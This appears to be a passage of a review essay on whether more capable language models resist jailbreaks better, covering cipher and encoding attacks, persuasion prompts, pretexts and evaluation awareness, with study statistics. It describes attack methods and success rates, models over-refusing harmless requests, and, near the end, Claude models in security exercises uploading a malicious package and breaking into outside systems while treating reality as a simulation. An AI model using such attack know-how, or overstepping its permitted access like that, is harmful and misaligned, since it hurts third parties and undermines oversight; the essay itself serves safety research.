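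The ten models refused 93.2% of requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% of those in Latin letters, though this drop in refusals produced few harmful answers. Of the replies to requests in Latin letters, 64.2% were off topic, and only 1.0% of all replies in the study contained specific harmful content.

Measuring harmful answers instead of refusals even reverses which model looks safer. Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the ten, refused 74% of the Arabic requests written in Latin letters, while Qwen3-4B refused 5%. But Gemma-3-27B also gave specific harmful content more often than any other model on these requests, in 4.0% of cases, because it understood far more of them. That is only eight answers out of 200, so its higher rate may not be reliable, but it is what one would expect if smaller models are harmless partly because they misunderstand requests.

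Models can also refuse encoded requests regardless of their content. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent harmful and harmless requests written in look-alike characters to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each of which could decode the characters at least 88% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Llama is slightly safer judged by harmful requests alone, but of the two, only Qwen seems to have based its refusals on the requests' content.

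Llama refused 83% of harmless plain-text requests when the researchers kept the wording that usually surrounds encoded attacks, up from 10% without that wording. The code itself was therefore not the main cause of its refusals. A low success rate for encoded requests can come from a model that recognises only the style of an attack.

Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its published stages of training. The difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in look-alike characters. Training in ordinary language thus increased the difference about as much for encoded requests as for plain ones, but it was still 34 points smaller for encoded requests at the end of training, compared with 35 at the start.

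### Codes fitted to the model

Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that newly invented letter codes didn't work, because models relied on codes from their pretraining data. Huang, Li and Tang (2024) found in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that newer models could learn an invented letter code during a conversation. The researchers could also adjust the code's difficulty to suit the model they were attacking.

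For most models, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the code got harder. Models understood and refused requests in an easy code, and wrote gibberish when the code was very hard. Stronger models needed harder codes for the attack to work best. In a small test with 35 requests and six tries at each, the strongest model in each family also had the highest peak success rate. The paper concludes that new vulnerabilities can emerge with scale.

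Their larger test doesn't rank the models by capability, however. It used the 320 requests of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and human reviewers removed answers that the automated judge had wrongly marked as harmful:

| Model | Invented codes | Tries per request | Any of 11 older codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
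| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest Claude model here, was the most vulnerable, but the small Haiku model was the second most vulnerable. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o mini, even with a few more tries. Allowing this many tries can hide real differences between models. On a separate set of 50 requests, the success rate reached 94% after 6 tries against Opus, but took 21 tries to reach 92% against Haiku, so Opus seems to have been easier to attack per try, at least on that set. On both sets, the GPT models don't fit the pattern of stronger models being more vulnerable.

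The last column shows how often at least one of 11 older, fixed codes worked. These codes worked less often on the stronger Claude models but more often on the stronger GPT model. Anthropic may have trained its later models to refuse well-known codes, and GPT-4o may be able to read more of them than GPT-4o mini. The effect of capability on a fixed code depends on how the developer has dealt with that code.

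Huang and colleagues suggest that translating a hard code takes up so much of a model's limited computation that it does everything else worse, including recognising harm. They point out that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fall as the code gets harder. If they are right, a stronger model should be safer against a code of any given difficulty, and an attacker would need a harder code to compensate. Mismatched generalization would also explain these results, since a harder code looks less like anything in the safety training.

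One of their experiments suggests that overload isn't the whole explanation. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the inputs and outputs of another copy of itself. The checking model only had to classify the conversation, not compose a coded answer, so it should have had computation to spare. Yet it lowered the attack success rate by only 10 percentage points, from 73.8%. A checker built on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack but blocked 96% of harmless requests. Matching the checker's capability to the model's did little good here, though Wei and colleagues' advice to do so for safety mechanisms seems right as far as it goes.

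### Reasoning models and newer systems

Reasoning models can decode a message before they answer it. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,583 harmful requests in nine codes, one code at a time. For eight of the codes, all of them simple, the model decoded at least 97% of the requests but answered harmfully only 16% to 27% of the time.

Results differed for combinations of codes. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, which changes one kind of capability without changing the underlying model. Reasoning made the model safer on the simplest inputs but more vulnerable on harder ones. With reasoning on, the attack success rate peaked at over 65%, at a higher level of difficulty than with reasoning off, partly because the model could still understand harder inputs.

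Comprehension doesn't explain the rise in success within the reasoning mode, however. From the simplest inputs to the most successful ones, the share of requests that the model could recover fell slightly, from 98% to 92%, while the success rate rose from 1.6% to 65.6%. By the formula, compliance given comprehension rose from about 2% to 72%. This fits the overload explanation better than any simple account in which the model fails to read the request.

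Two features of the experiment complicate this. The team used 125 requests that o4-mini had refused in every single code, which probably made simple codes look weaker than they are. The team also placed each encoded request in a fictional story, so the attack relied partly on a pretext, and the figures don't show how much the story contributed.

More recent models can learn invented codes that their predecessors couldn't. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested several commercial models with reasoning switched off. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 produced gibberish or vague text and never gave a usable harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash learned the code and gave harmful answers in all five trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five, though with little detail.

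GPT-5.5 could also use the code, but it refused in four of its five trials and wrote those refusals in the code. Adding another known jailbreak method overcame its resistance. Five trials per model are too few to rank the models, but GPT-5.5's results show that much of a model's safety training can still apply when it learns an unfamiliar code.

Rivasseau switched reasoning off because models with reasoning on translated the message into English first, and their safety training then worked. *Recoverable but Unused* reports a similar result. Gemma-3-4B refused 34% of one set of rewritten Hindi requests, but 86% when it had to decode them before answering. By June 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which doesn't let users turn reasoning off. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning models were vulnerable to harder combinations of codes, so forced reasoning is a better defence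 against easy codes than hard ones.

Recent models still differ in their ability to read encoded requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, a difference that also affects the quality of the answer an attacker gets.

### When every model can read the code

A weaker model's protection should disappear once it can read the code as well as a stronger one. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, measured decoding and attack success separately for four models, using 50 harmful requests. All four could read one simple code that the researchers had devised. The plain-text column gives results for the same requests without a code, but with an added sentence that pushed for a harmful answer:

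| Model | Plain text: harmful answers | Simple code: decoded | Simple code: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 82% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 90% | 88% |

The small Llama model gave the most harmful answers and GPT-4o the fewest. Handa and colleagues conclude that where two models decode equally well, the larger one tends to be safer. The plain-text results weaken that conclusion, because the Llama models were already easy to push into harmful answers without a code. Encoding the request raised harmful answers by 40 points for GPT-4o and 58 for Gemini, but only 6 and 22 for the two Llama models. GPT-4o remained the safest because it gave the fewest harmful answers to plain-text requests, even though encoding increased them sharply.

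GPT-4o's results also differed between codes it could read equally well. It decoded every Base64 request and gave harmful answers to only 10%, compared with 40% for the newly devised code. Developers have known about Base64 attacks since at least 2023, and safety training probably covers them now. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B could also read most Base64 requests, and gave harmful answers to 46% and 44%.

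When the researchers applied two codes in succession, GPT-4o's advantage disappeared. In the most successful combination, it decoded 92% of the requests and answered 78% harmfully, while the other models decoded 8% or less and answered between 24% and 46% harmfully. The other models' harmful response rates are odd, since models shouldn't be able to answer requests they can't decode. Handa and colleagues think the models guessed the meaning from fragments. The automated judge may also have marked some irrelevant answers as harmful.

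Models of different sizes within one family are easier to compare, since the developer's safety work is probably similar. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports Base64 results for two Qwen2.5 models that could decode it, and leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which couldn't. The 14B model gave clearly harmful answers to 20.9% of requests and the 32B model to 17.8%. That difference is well within the margins of error, so size had little effect when both models could decode Base64.

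Models that can all read a code may still differ widely in how they respond to it. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues tested two reasoning models on their 125 difficult requests, written in five older codes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests in any one code, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, gave them to between 44% and 56%. Safety training can explain a gap that large, but the ability to read the codes can't. Niloy and Rahaman found that disguised requests had some success against all seven models they tested, including four that never gave a harmful answer to a plain request.

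Weaker models seem to have only a temporary advantage against any particular code. Once they can read it, they do about as badly as stronger models or worse, and developers can train the stronger ones to refuse harmful requests written in it. But an attacker can always devise a harder code that only the strongest models can read, and the weaker ones are then protected again. This protection is of little use, because a model that can't read harmful requests in a code can't help with harmless ones either.

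Failing to understand a request protects weaker models much less against pretexts than against codes, so the large differences between models on encoded requests are a poor guide to how the same models will respond to a false story. The SelfCipher result is more relevant because both models understood the prompts and the more capable one still complied more often.

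## Persuasion and the weight a model gives to reasons

Persuasion prompts use ordinary language, so even a weak model can usually tell what they ask for, but it may not understand the reason given. A small model may understand only that someone wants a phishing email, while a more capable one also follows the argument that staff can't learn to spot such emails without seeing examples. If following an argument makes a model more likely to act on it, persuasion should work better on more capable models. But a more capable model may also be better at noticing when a reason is weak or has nothing to do with whether the answer could cause harm, which should make it harder to persuade. Both could be true of the same model, which might respond more to good reasons and less to bad ones.

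### Forty techniques and fifty requests

The best-known evidence that stronger models are easier to persuade comes from Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They sorted 40 techniques from psychology, marketing and other social sciences into 13 groups. Some of the techniques are pretexts, such as claiming a false identity, but others, such as compliments and logical arguments, don't require a lie.

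Chat models often refused to write persuasive versions of harmful requests, so the researchers trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to do it. They first tested the ordinary GPT-3.5 on 33,600 of these prompts, with 20 versions for each combination of 42 requests and all 40 techniques. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but not the persuasive versions. Logical arguments and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of misuse. Threats generally did poorly.

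In a second test, the researchers compared five models. They retrained their rewording model on 230 prompts that had worked in the first test, then tried to get each of the five models to answer 50 harmful requests. For each request, they tried the techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until one worked. A full run through all 40 techniques counted as one trial, and they allowed up to ten trials, or 400 prompts, per request. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

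| Target model | Success within 3 trials | Success within 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | – |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – |

The attack also had little success against the Claude models over ten trials.

### A lead of one request

Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and concluded that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion, possibly because they understand it better. Persuasion succeeded on 44 of 50 requests (88%) with GPT-4 and 43 (86%) with GPT-3.5, a difference of one request. After ten trials, GPT-3.5 was the more vulnerable model, also by one request. These differences are too small to support the conclusion.

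The attack also succeeded more often against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5 after one trial, which suggests that GPT-4 complied sooner. This comparison is more useful than the three-trial one in one way, because the attack had not yet worked on nearly every request. But the two comparisons aren't independent, since they use the same 50 requests and the three-trial figures include every success from the first trial. Even one trial allows 40 prompts, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a single persuasive message works.

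Llama-2 7B complied with ten fewer requests than GPT-4 within three trials, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two models come from different companies and had different safety training, so the difference can't be attributed to capability.

The design could also have biased the comparison between the GPT models in either direction. The researchers had tuned the attack on prompts that worked against GPT-3.5, which probably made GPT-3.5 look more vulnerable. But the judge gave a 5 only to detailed harmful answers, and the researchers counted vaguer ones as refusals. GPT-4 would therefore look easier to persuade if it wrote more detailed answers, even if it was no more willing to help than GPT-3.5.

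The paper's tests of defences offer better support for its claim. When the researchers gave the models a standing instruction to resist persuasion, the ten-trial attack still succeeded on 19 requests to GPT-4 (38%) but only 6 to GPT-3.5 (12%), a difference too large to blame on chance. GPT-4 may have been worse at resisting arguments, or the instruction may have made GPT-3.5 refuse more requests of every kind. The team measured the instruction's effect on ordinary usefulness only for GPT-4, where it was small.

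Another defence used a separate model to reduce each prompt to its core request before it reached the target model. The attack success rate fell to 2% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-3.5. Both models usually refused once the persuasion was removed, so they could still identify requests they should refuse.

Claude's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that understanding an argument makes a model act on it. Claude 2 was much more capable than Llama-2 7B, yet the attack never worked on it within three trials. Zeng and colleagues allow for this by adding a condition to their claim, "if the model family is susceptible to persuasion". With that condition, the claim about newer and older models rests on one pair of models from one company.

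The persuasive prompts never succeeded against Claude, but Claude may have been rejecting suspicious prompts in general rather than weighing the arguments well. None of the four other attacks in the comparison succeeded on more than 4% of requests to either Claude model, and Wei and colleagues had found that an earlier version refused even a harmless question when it came with a role-play prompt. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of feedback from AI models in training may have helped Claude resist.

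Wang and colleagues compared two Llama models trained on the same safety data and found that persuasion prompts worked less often on the larger one, which suggests the opposite. Their comparison is imperfect, but it is a fairer test of size than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

### Persuasion against a control

When an attacker can try hundreds of prompts, the success rate reflects persistence as well as persuasion. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion more directly by pairing each persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone. Their coauthor Robert Cialdini is a psychologist known for seven principles of persuasion: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (an appeal to what other people do) and unity (an appeal to a shared identity).

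The team asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran a thousand conversations for each combination of request and persuasion principle, both with and without the persuasion, for a total of 28,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. In the lidocaine conversations, the model complied 4.7% of the time when someone who knew nothing about AI had supposedly vouched for the request, and 95.2% of the time when a famous AI expert had.

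Compliance varied just as much among the control prompts, with GPT-4o mini answering the lidocaine question between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time. A model this sensitive to incidental wording doesn't seem to be weighing reasons carefully, and the apparent strength of each principle depends heavily on how the researchers worded both the persuasive prompt and its control. In another 70,000 conversations, with three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect was smaller, at 28 percentage points.

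A pilot study repeated the experiment on the larger GPT-4o. In 12 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt, so persuasion couldn't raise compliance further. In 10 others it never complied, with or without persuasion. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Across all 49 combinations, persuasion therefore raised compliance by at most about 6 percentage points, compared with 28 to 39 for GPT-4o mini.

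That supports the rival hypothesis, though it doesn't make GPT-4o the safer model overall. It complied with about 37% of the control prompts across all 49 combinations, so it often helped without persuasion. The researchers also reused the prompts from the smaller model, and different ones might have worked better on GPT-4o.

### Newer models and subtler appeals

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a stricter study by the same group, tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked how to make six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, counting partial answers that named ingredients but left out quantities or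 temperatures.

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Commitment, or getting agreement to a milder request first, raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the asker was a stranger and 66% when the prompt made the asker a relative.

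The 16-point average rise is much smaller than the first study's 39 points, even though the researchers left out substances for which persuasion could not produce a rise. But they also changed the models, requests, prompts and scoring, so the difference can't be attributed to capability alone.

The newer models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of how they resist. In it, they sometimes identified attempts at persuasion, for example by noting that the user was flattering them. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance "plummets" when a model detects a tactic. The rival hypothesis predicts this, but the article gives no figures. The researchers also had to make their appeals subtler for the newer models, so the 16 points may understate how much harder these models are to persuade with obvious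 tactics.

Even the newer models sometimes gave weight to things that shouldn't matter. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to do something after being told that people in a survey said they should, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. The models therefore responded to the content of the appeal and not just its form, even though public opinion doesn't make drug instructions any safer to give out.

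All three models are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. The study shows that recent models with reasoning switched on can still be persuaded, but it does not show whether the larger versions are easier or harder to persuade.

### Different models, different appeals

Different models respond to different persuasive appeals, which suggests that susceptibility to persuasion is not a single trait that grows with capability. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, had an uncensored model rewrite 520 harmful requests using each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, then sent the results to six openly available models. Appeals to authority were the most effective against Gemma and Phi-4 but the least effective against Llama 3. DeepSeek-R1 responded most to appeals to a shared identity.

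At least one of the seven versions worked on 28% of requests to Llama 2 and 72% of requests to Vicuna, with the other four models in between. Plain requests succeeded between 1% and 21% of the time, but the researchers tried each only once, so part of the increase comes from the six extra tries.

Whether Llama 3 looks more vulnerable to persuasion than the older Llama 2 depends on the measure. Persuasion worked on 46% of requests to Llama 3, up from 28% for Llama 2. But when a separate program scored how much harmful information the answers contained, from 0 to 1, the averages were almost the same, at 0.079 and 0.072. Llama 3 seems to have refused less often without providing much more harmful information.

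### Persuasion in languages a model knows well

Another way to test the effect of understanding is to try the same appeals in languages a model knows to different degrees. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful requests with six persuasion techniques, translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and tested them on five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. On average, the attacks succeeded 72% of the time in Hindi, 67% in Marathi, 66% in Bengali and 59% in Punjabi. The researchers suggest that greater fluency makes a model more responsive to persuasion.

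The English results don't fit this well. The models probably know English best, yet the attacks succeeded only 66% of the time in English, less than in Hindi. Safety training is also mostly in English, which may cancel out the effect of fluency.

Hindi's lead also depends on one model, Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English. The attacks worked on it 68% of the time in Hindi, but 26% in Bengali and 23% in Punjabi. Across the other four models, the attacks worked most often in Bengali, at 76%, compared with 73% in Hindi. Nanda's low rates in Bengali and Punjabi came mostly from outright refusals, which made up more than half of its replies in each language. It may have refused because it detected the harm or because it couldn't interpret the request.

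In a further experiment, Mondal and colleagues gave the model Punjabi prompts about illegal activity and told it to answer in English. The success rate rose from 69% to 82%, although the persuasive arguments were the same and still in Punjabi. At least part of the model's apparent safety in Punjabi therefore came from poor answers rather than a failure to understand the arguments.

The team also tested two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini, on requests involving physical harm. The attacks succeeded 47% and 46% of the time respectively, compared with an average of 72% for the five original models on the same kind of request. Attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded least often in Hindi, at 35%, and more than half the time in Bengali and Punjabi. These results favour the view that better models resist persuasion more, although safety training could also explain them.

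Persuasion itself greatly raised the success rate of attacks on some of the original models. Compared with plain requests in the four Indian languages, it added an average of 39 points for Qwen3-8B and 32 for Gemma3-4B, but only 11 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model already answered many of the plain requests, so its rate had less room to rise.

### Updating on a reason and yielding to one

A model can be right to comply after a user gives a reason. For example, it may be sensible to show a phishing email to someone who trains staff to recognise them. A model updates when it gives a reason the weight it deserves, and yields when it complies for a reason that is irrelevant or too weak to justify the answer.

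Probability theory gives a rough guide to how much a reason should count. Suppose the model starts with some odds that the person asking means harm. After hearing the reason, the odds should be:

**new odds = old odds × (share of harmful askers who give the reason ÷ share of honest askers who give it)**

Suppose one asker in ten means harm, so the odds of harm are 1 to 9 before the asker gives a reason. If 60% of honest askers and 30% of harmful ones give a certain reason, hearing it should halve the odds to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. But if harmful askers learn that the reason works and start using it as often as honest ones, hearing it should not change the odds.

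The possible harm matters too. A 5% chance of helping someone with a prank may be acceptable when the same chance of helping someone make a weapon is not. So a capable model may understand a reason, believe it more readily than a weaker model would, and still refuse.

Praise and urgency are almost no evidence of whether the asker means harm, so a model that gives out drug instructions because of them is giving in to persuasion. The insult requests in the first study by Meincke and colleagues are less clear. In many of the prompts, the user said they wouldn't mind, and calling someone a jerk at their own request does little harm, so complying may have been reasonable with or without persuasion.

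The techniques in the study by Zeng and colleagues also differ in whether they can give a model a good reason to answer. A logical argument can, and the researchers note that police may need detailed information about drug smuggling to prevent it. The study's judge scored only the answer, so the success rate doesn't separate arguments that deserved some weight from those that deserved none.

A better test would send models of different sizes the same request, once with a relevant reason and once with an irrelevant one. If more capable models weigh reasons better, the gap between the two compliance rates should grow with capability. If they respond more to anything that sounds like a reason, both rates should rise.

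### Persuading a model that grades

Yielding is easier to identify when there is a correct answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models maths solutions containing deliberate errors and asked them to mark each from 0 to 5. The researchers then added persuasive sentences without changing the mathematics, so any increase in the score was a mistake. Some of these sentences praised the grader, and others claimed that most people agreed with the solution.

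They concluded that greater size doesn't reliably protect a model and sometimes makes it more vulnerable. GPT-4o raised its scores in more cases than GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in more cases than the 8B version. Each case is one of seven techniques on one of six sets of problems, which makes 42 cases per model. Counting the increases and averaging all the changes in the published scores gives a less clear picture:

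| Grader | Cases with a higher score, of 42 | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | +2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | −1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | −0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | −1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | +0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | +3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30 | +1.1% |

Persuasion usually lowered the scores given by both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the two models differed by only three cases. The larger Llama did raise its scores more often than the smaller one, but the smaller one's scores moved more, by an average of 2.8% in either direction, compared with 1.2% for the 70B model. Among the Qwen models, the average increase rose from 2.6% at 1B to 3.1% at 7B, then fell to 1.5% at 14B and 1.1% at 72B.

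GPT-4o gave lower average scores on all six sets of problems when a solution came with a claim that most people agreed with it. It may have treated the claim as a sign of manipulation, much as Dolan reports newer models do when they detect a persuasion tactic. Hwang and colleagues consider it acceptable for a grader to penalise manipulation, but a student who adds an honest remark about how many people agree would also lose marks.

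The graders' skill at mathematics affected their scores far more than persuasion did. Without persuasive sentences, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions an average score of about 4.1 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave them about 3.0. Most of the persuasive sentences changed either model's average by less than 0.2 points.

Asking a grader model to explain its assessment before giving a score didn't reliably help it resist persuasion. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect of persuasion tended to grow, because the explanation often included the persuasive language.

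## Recognising fabricated context, and the claims no model can check

A model can sometimes recognise a fabricated context by the mistakes in it. Suppose someone claims to work for a town's road department and asks how to take down a stop sign. If they later mention living in another country, the two statements probably conflict. If they can't say which sign has to go or why, the story lacks details that a real road worker would know. And if they ask which saw makes the least noise at night, the request goes beyond the stated purpose, since a road crew has no reason to hide. To notice these problems, a model has to know something about road crews and remember what the person said earlier. More capable models tend to be better at both, which is the main reason to expect them to resist pretexts.

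This helps only if the story contains a mistake, though, and a model that notices the mistake may still go ahead.

### Telling a test from real use

Much of the evidence on whether models recognise false settings comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Safety tests often involve invented companies, documents and users, so a model that recognises a test has noticed that its context is artificial. Researchers usually measure this ability by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

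In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a working product, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, which measures how well these scores separated tests from real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. At each of three companies the newest model did best, with the AUROC rising from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google. Anthropic's lowest result came from Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the company's rise reflects model size as well as generation.

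The evidence on size alone is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity on prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested ordinary use, and took the difference between the two averages. They then tested how well this difference separated 400 other prompts into the same two groups. Separation improved with size along a smooth curve, but the team had left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit it, over concerns that they had seen benchmark data in training.

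*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied much the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no consistent effect of size. The AUROC for Qwen rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. For Gemma 2 it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. When Manek asked the models directly which prompts were tests, the smallest Gemma was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%, no better than guessing. Manek ran two checks and found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts. The improvement in commercial models may therefore come more from changes in training than from size.

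A model's answers also don't always reflect the information in its internal activity. Llama 3.2-1B had the strongest internal signal in Manek's study, at 0.87, but was right only 51% of the time when asked, and 40% of its answers were unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity distinguished tests from real use in all six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7. Similarly, some small models could identify the meaning of a disguised request but didn't use it in their replies.

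### Suspicion in the wrong place

Recognising tests is a different skill from recognising lies, and a tendency to suspect tests can even help an attacker. Testers usually hide that they are running a test, whereas attackers often claim that a real situation is only an exercise. One actor, for example, told Gemini that a break-in was part of a competition. A model that is quick to conclude that its situation isn't real will readily accept such a claim.

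Models do seem to lean towards calling a conversation a test when asked. Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts based on real coding sessions, and about half of the answers called these sessions tests. The AUROC doesn't capture such mistakes because it measures only whether tests score higher than real use, and a model can rank them correctly while calling half of real use a test. The judgments also depended on which model had written the replies in the transcript, although that has no bearing on whether the user was real.

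Asking the models about tests may itself have introduced the idea. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal activity that didn't depend on asking. Signs of test recognition appeared in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

Most real conversations are harmless, however, and misplaced suspicion is probably a greater risk where the stakes are high. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could reasonably take a high-stakes task for a test in any setting, because companies probably don't yet use models for such work. A model that reasons this way will be most inclined to think it is being tested when a mistake would do the most damage.

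A model that correctly suspects a test may still act unsafely. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the tasks that aroused it may simply have looked more dangerous. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response. It then decided that it was probably meant to pour the liquid, and poured it.

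This also makes results on pretexts harder to interpret. A model's refusal rate overstates its resistance to real attackers if it refuses invented ones because it recognises the test, and understates it if it complies because it thinks nothing is at stake. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

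### Believing a claim about the real world

Some models accept a statement about the outside world with no evidence at all. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualCrime*, had eight models plan and carry out crimes in a text-based game, which the instructions described as a simulation. Afterwards they showed each model the log of its own actions and, in some versions, claimed that a user had carried out the plan in real life. A stronger version of the claim added that there were complete records and evidence of this. In a further variation, the prompt also said that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had come up with the plan. The models then had to say whether the claim was credible:

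| Model | Called the stronger claim credible | Same claim, with responsibility at stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.0% | 7.5% |
| Doubao-1.6 | 46.9% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 0% | not tested |

The rate of believing the claim fell from 87.2% for GPT-4.1 to almost nothing for GPT-5, as one would expect if more capable models were harder to fool. But skill at the game didn't predict scepticism. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-5's actions at least partly succeeded about equally often, 73% and 74% of the time, yet the two models were at opposite extremes in believing the claim. Haiku 4.5's 0% is hard to interpret and may reflect refusals more than disbelief, because the model refused to answer the accompanying questions in every run that included a claim about real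 life.

The second column shows that the models judged credibility on more than evidence. Adding a sentence about responsibility gave no new information about whether the crime had happened, but Qwen3-Max went from usually believing the claim to almost never believing it.

A model could disbelieve the claim and still act differently because of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever called the claim credible, yet its refusal rate on questions about the log rose from 4.5% with no added claims to 73.2% with the stronger claim and responsibility at stake.

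GPT-5 and the other sceptical models were right to reject the claim, since nobody had carried out the crimes. But if a model always kept believing it was in a simulation, it would also reject the claim when its actions really were affecting people.

### Capable models that discounted reality

That happened in 2026, when several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret text on a target system. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access.

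The models received a false statement about their setting, along with plenty of evidence against it. Nobody meant to deceive them, so these weren't pretext attacks. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

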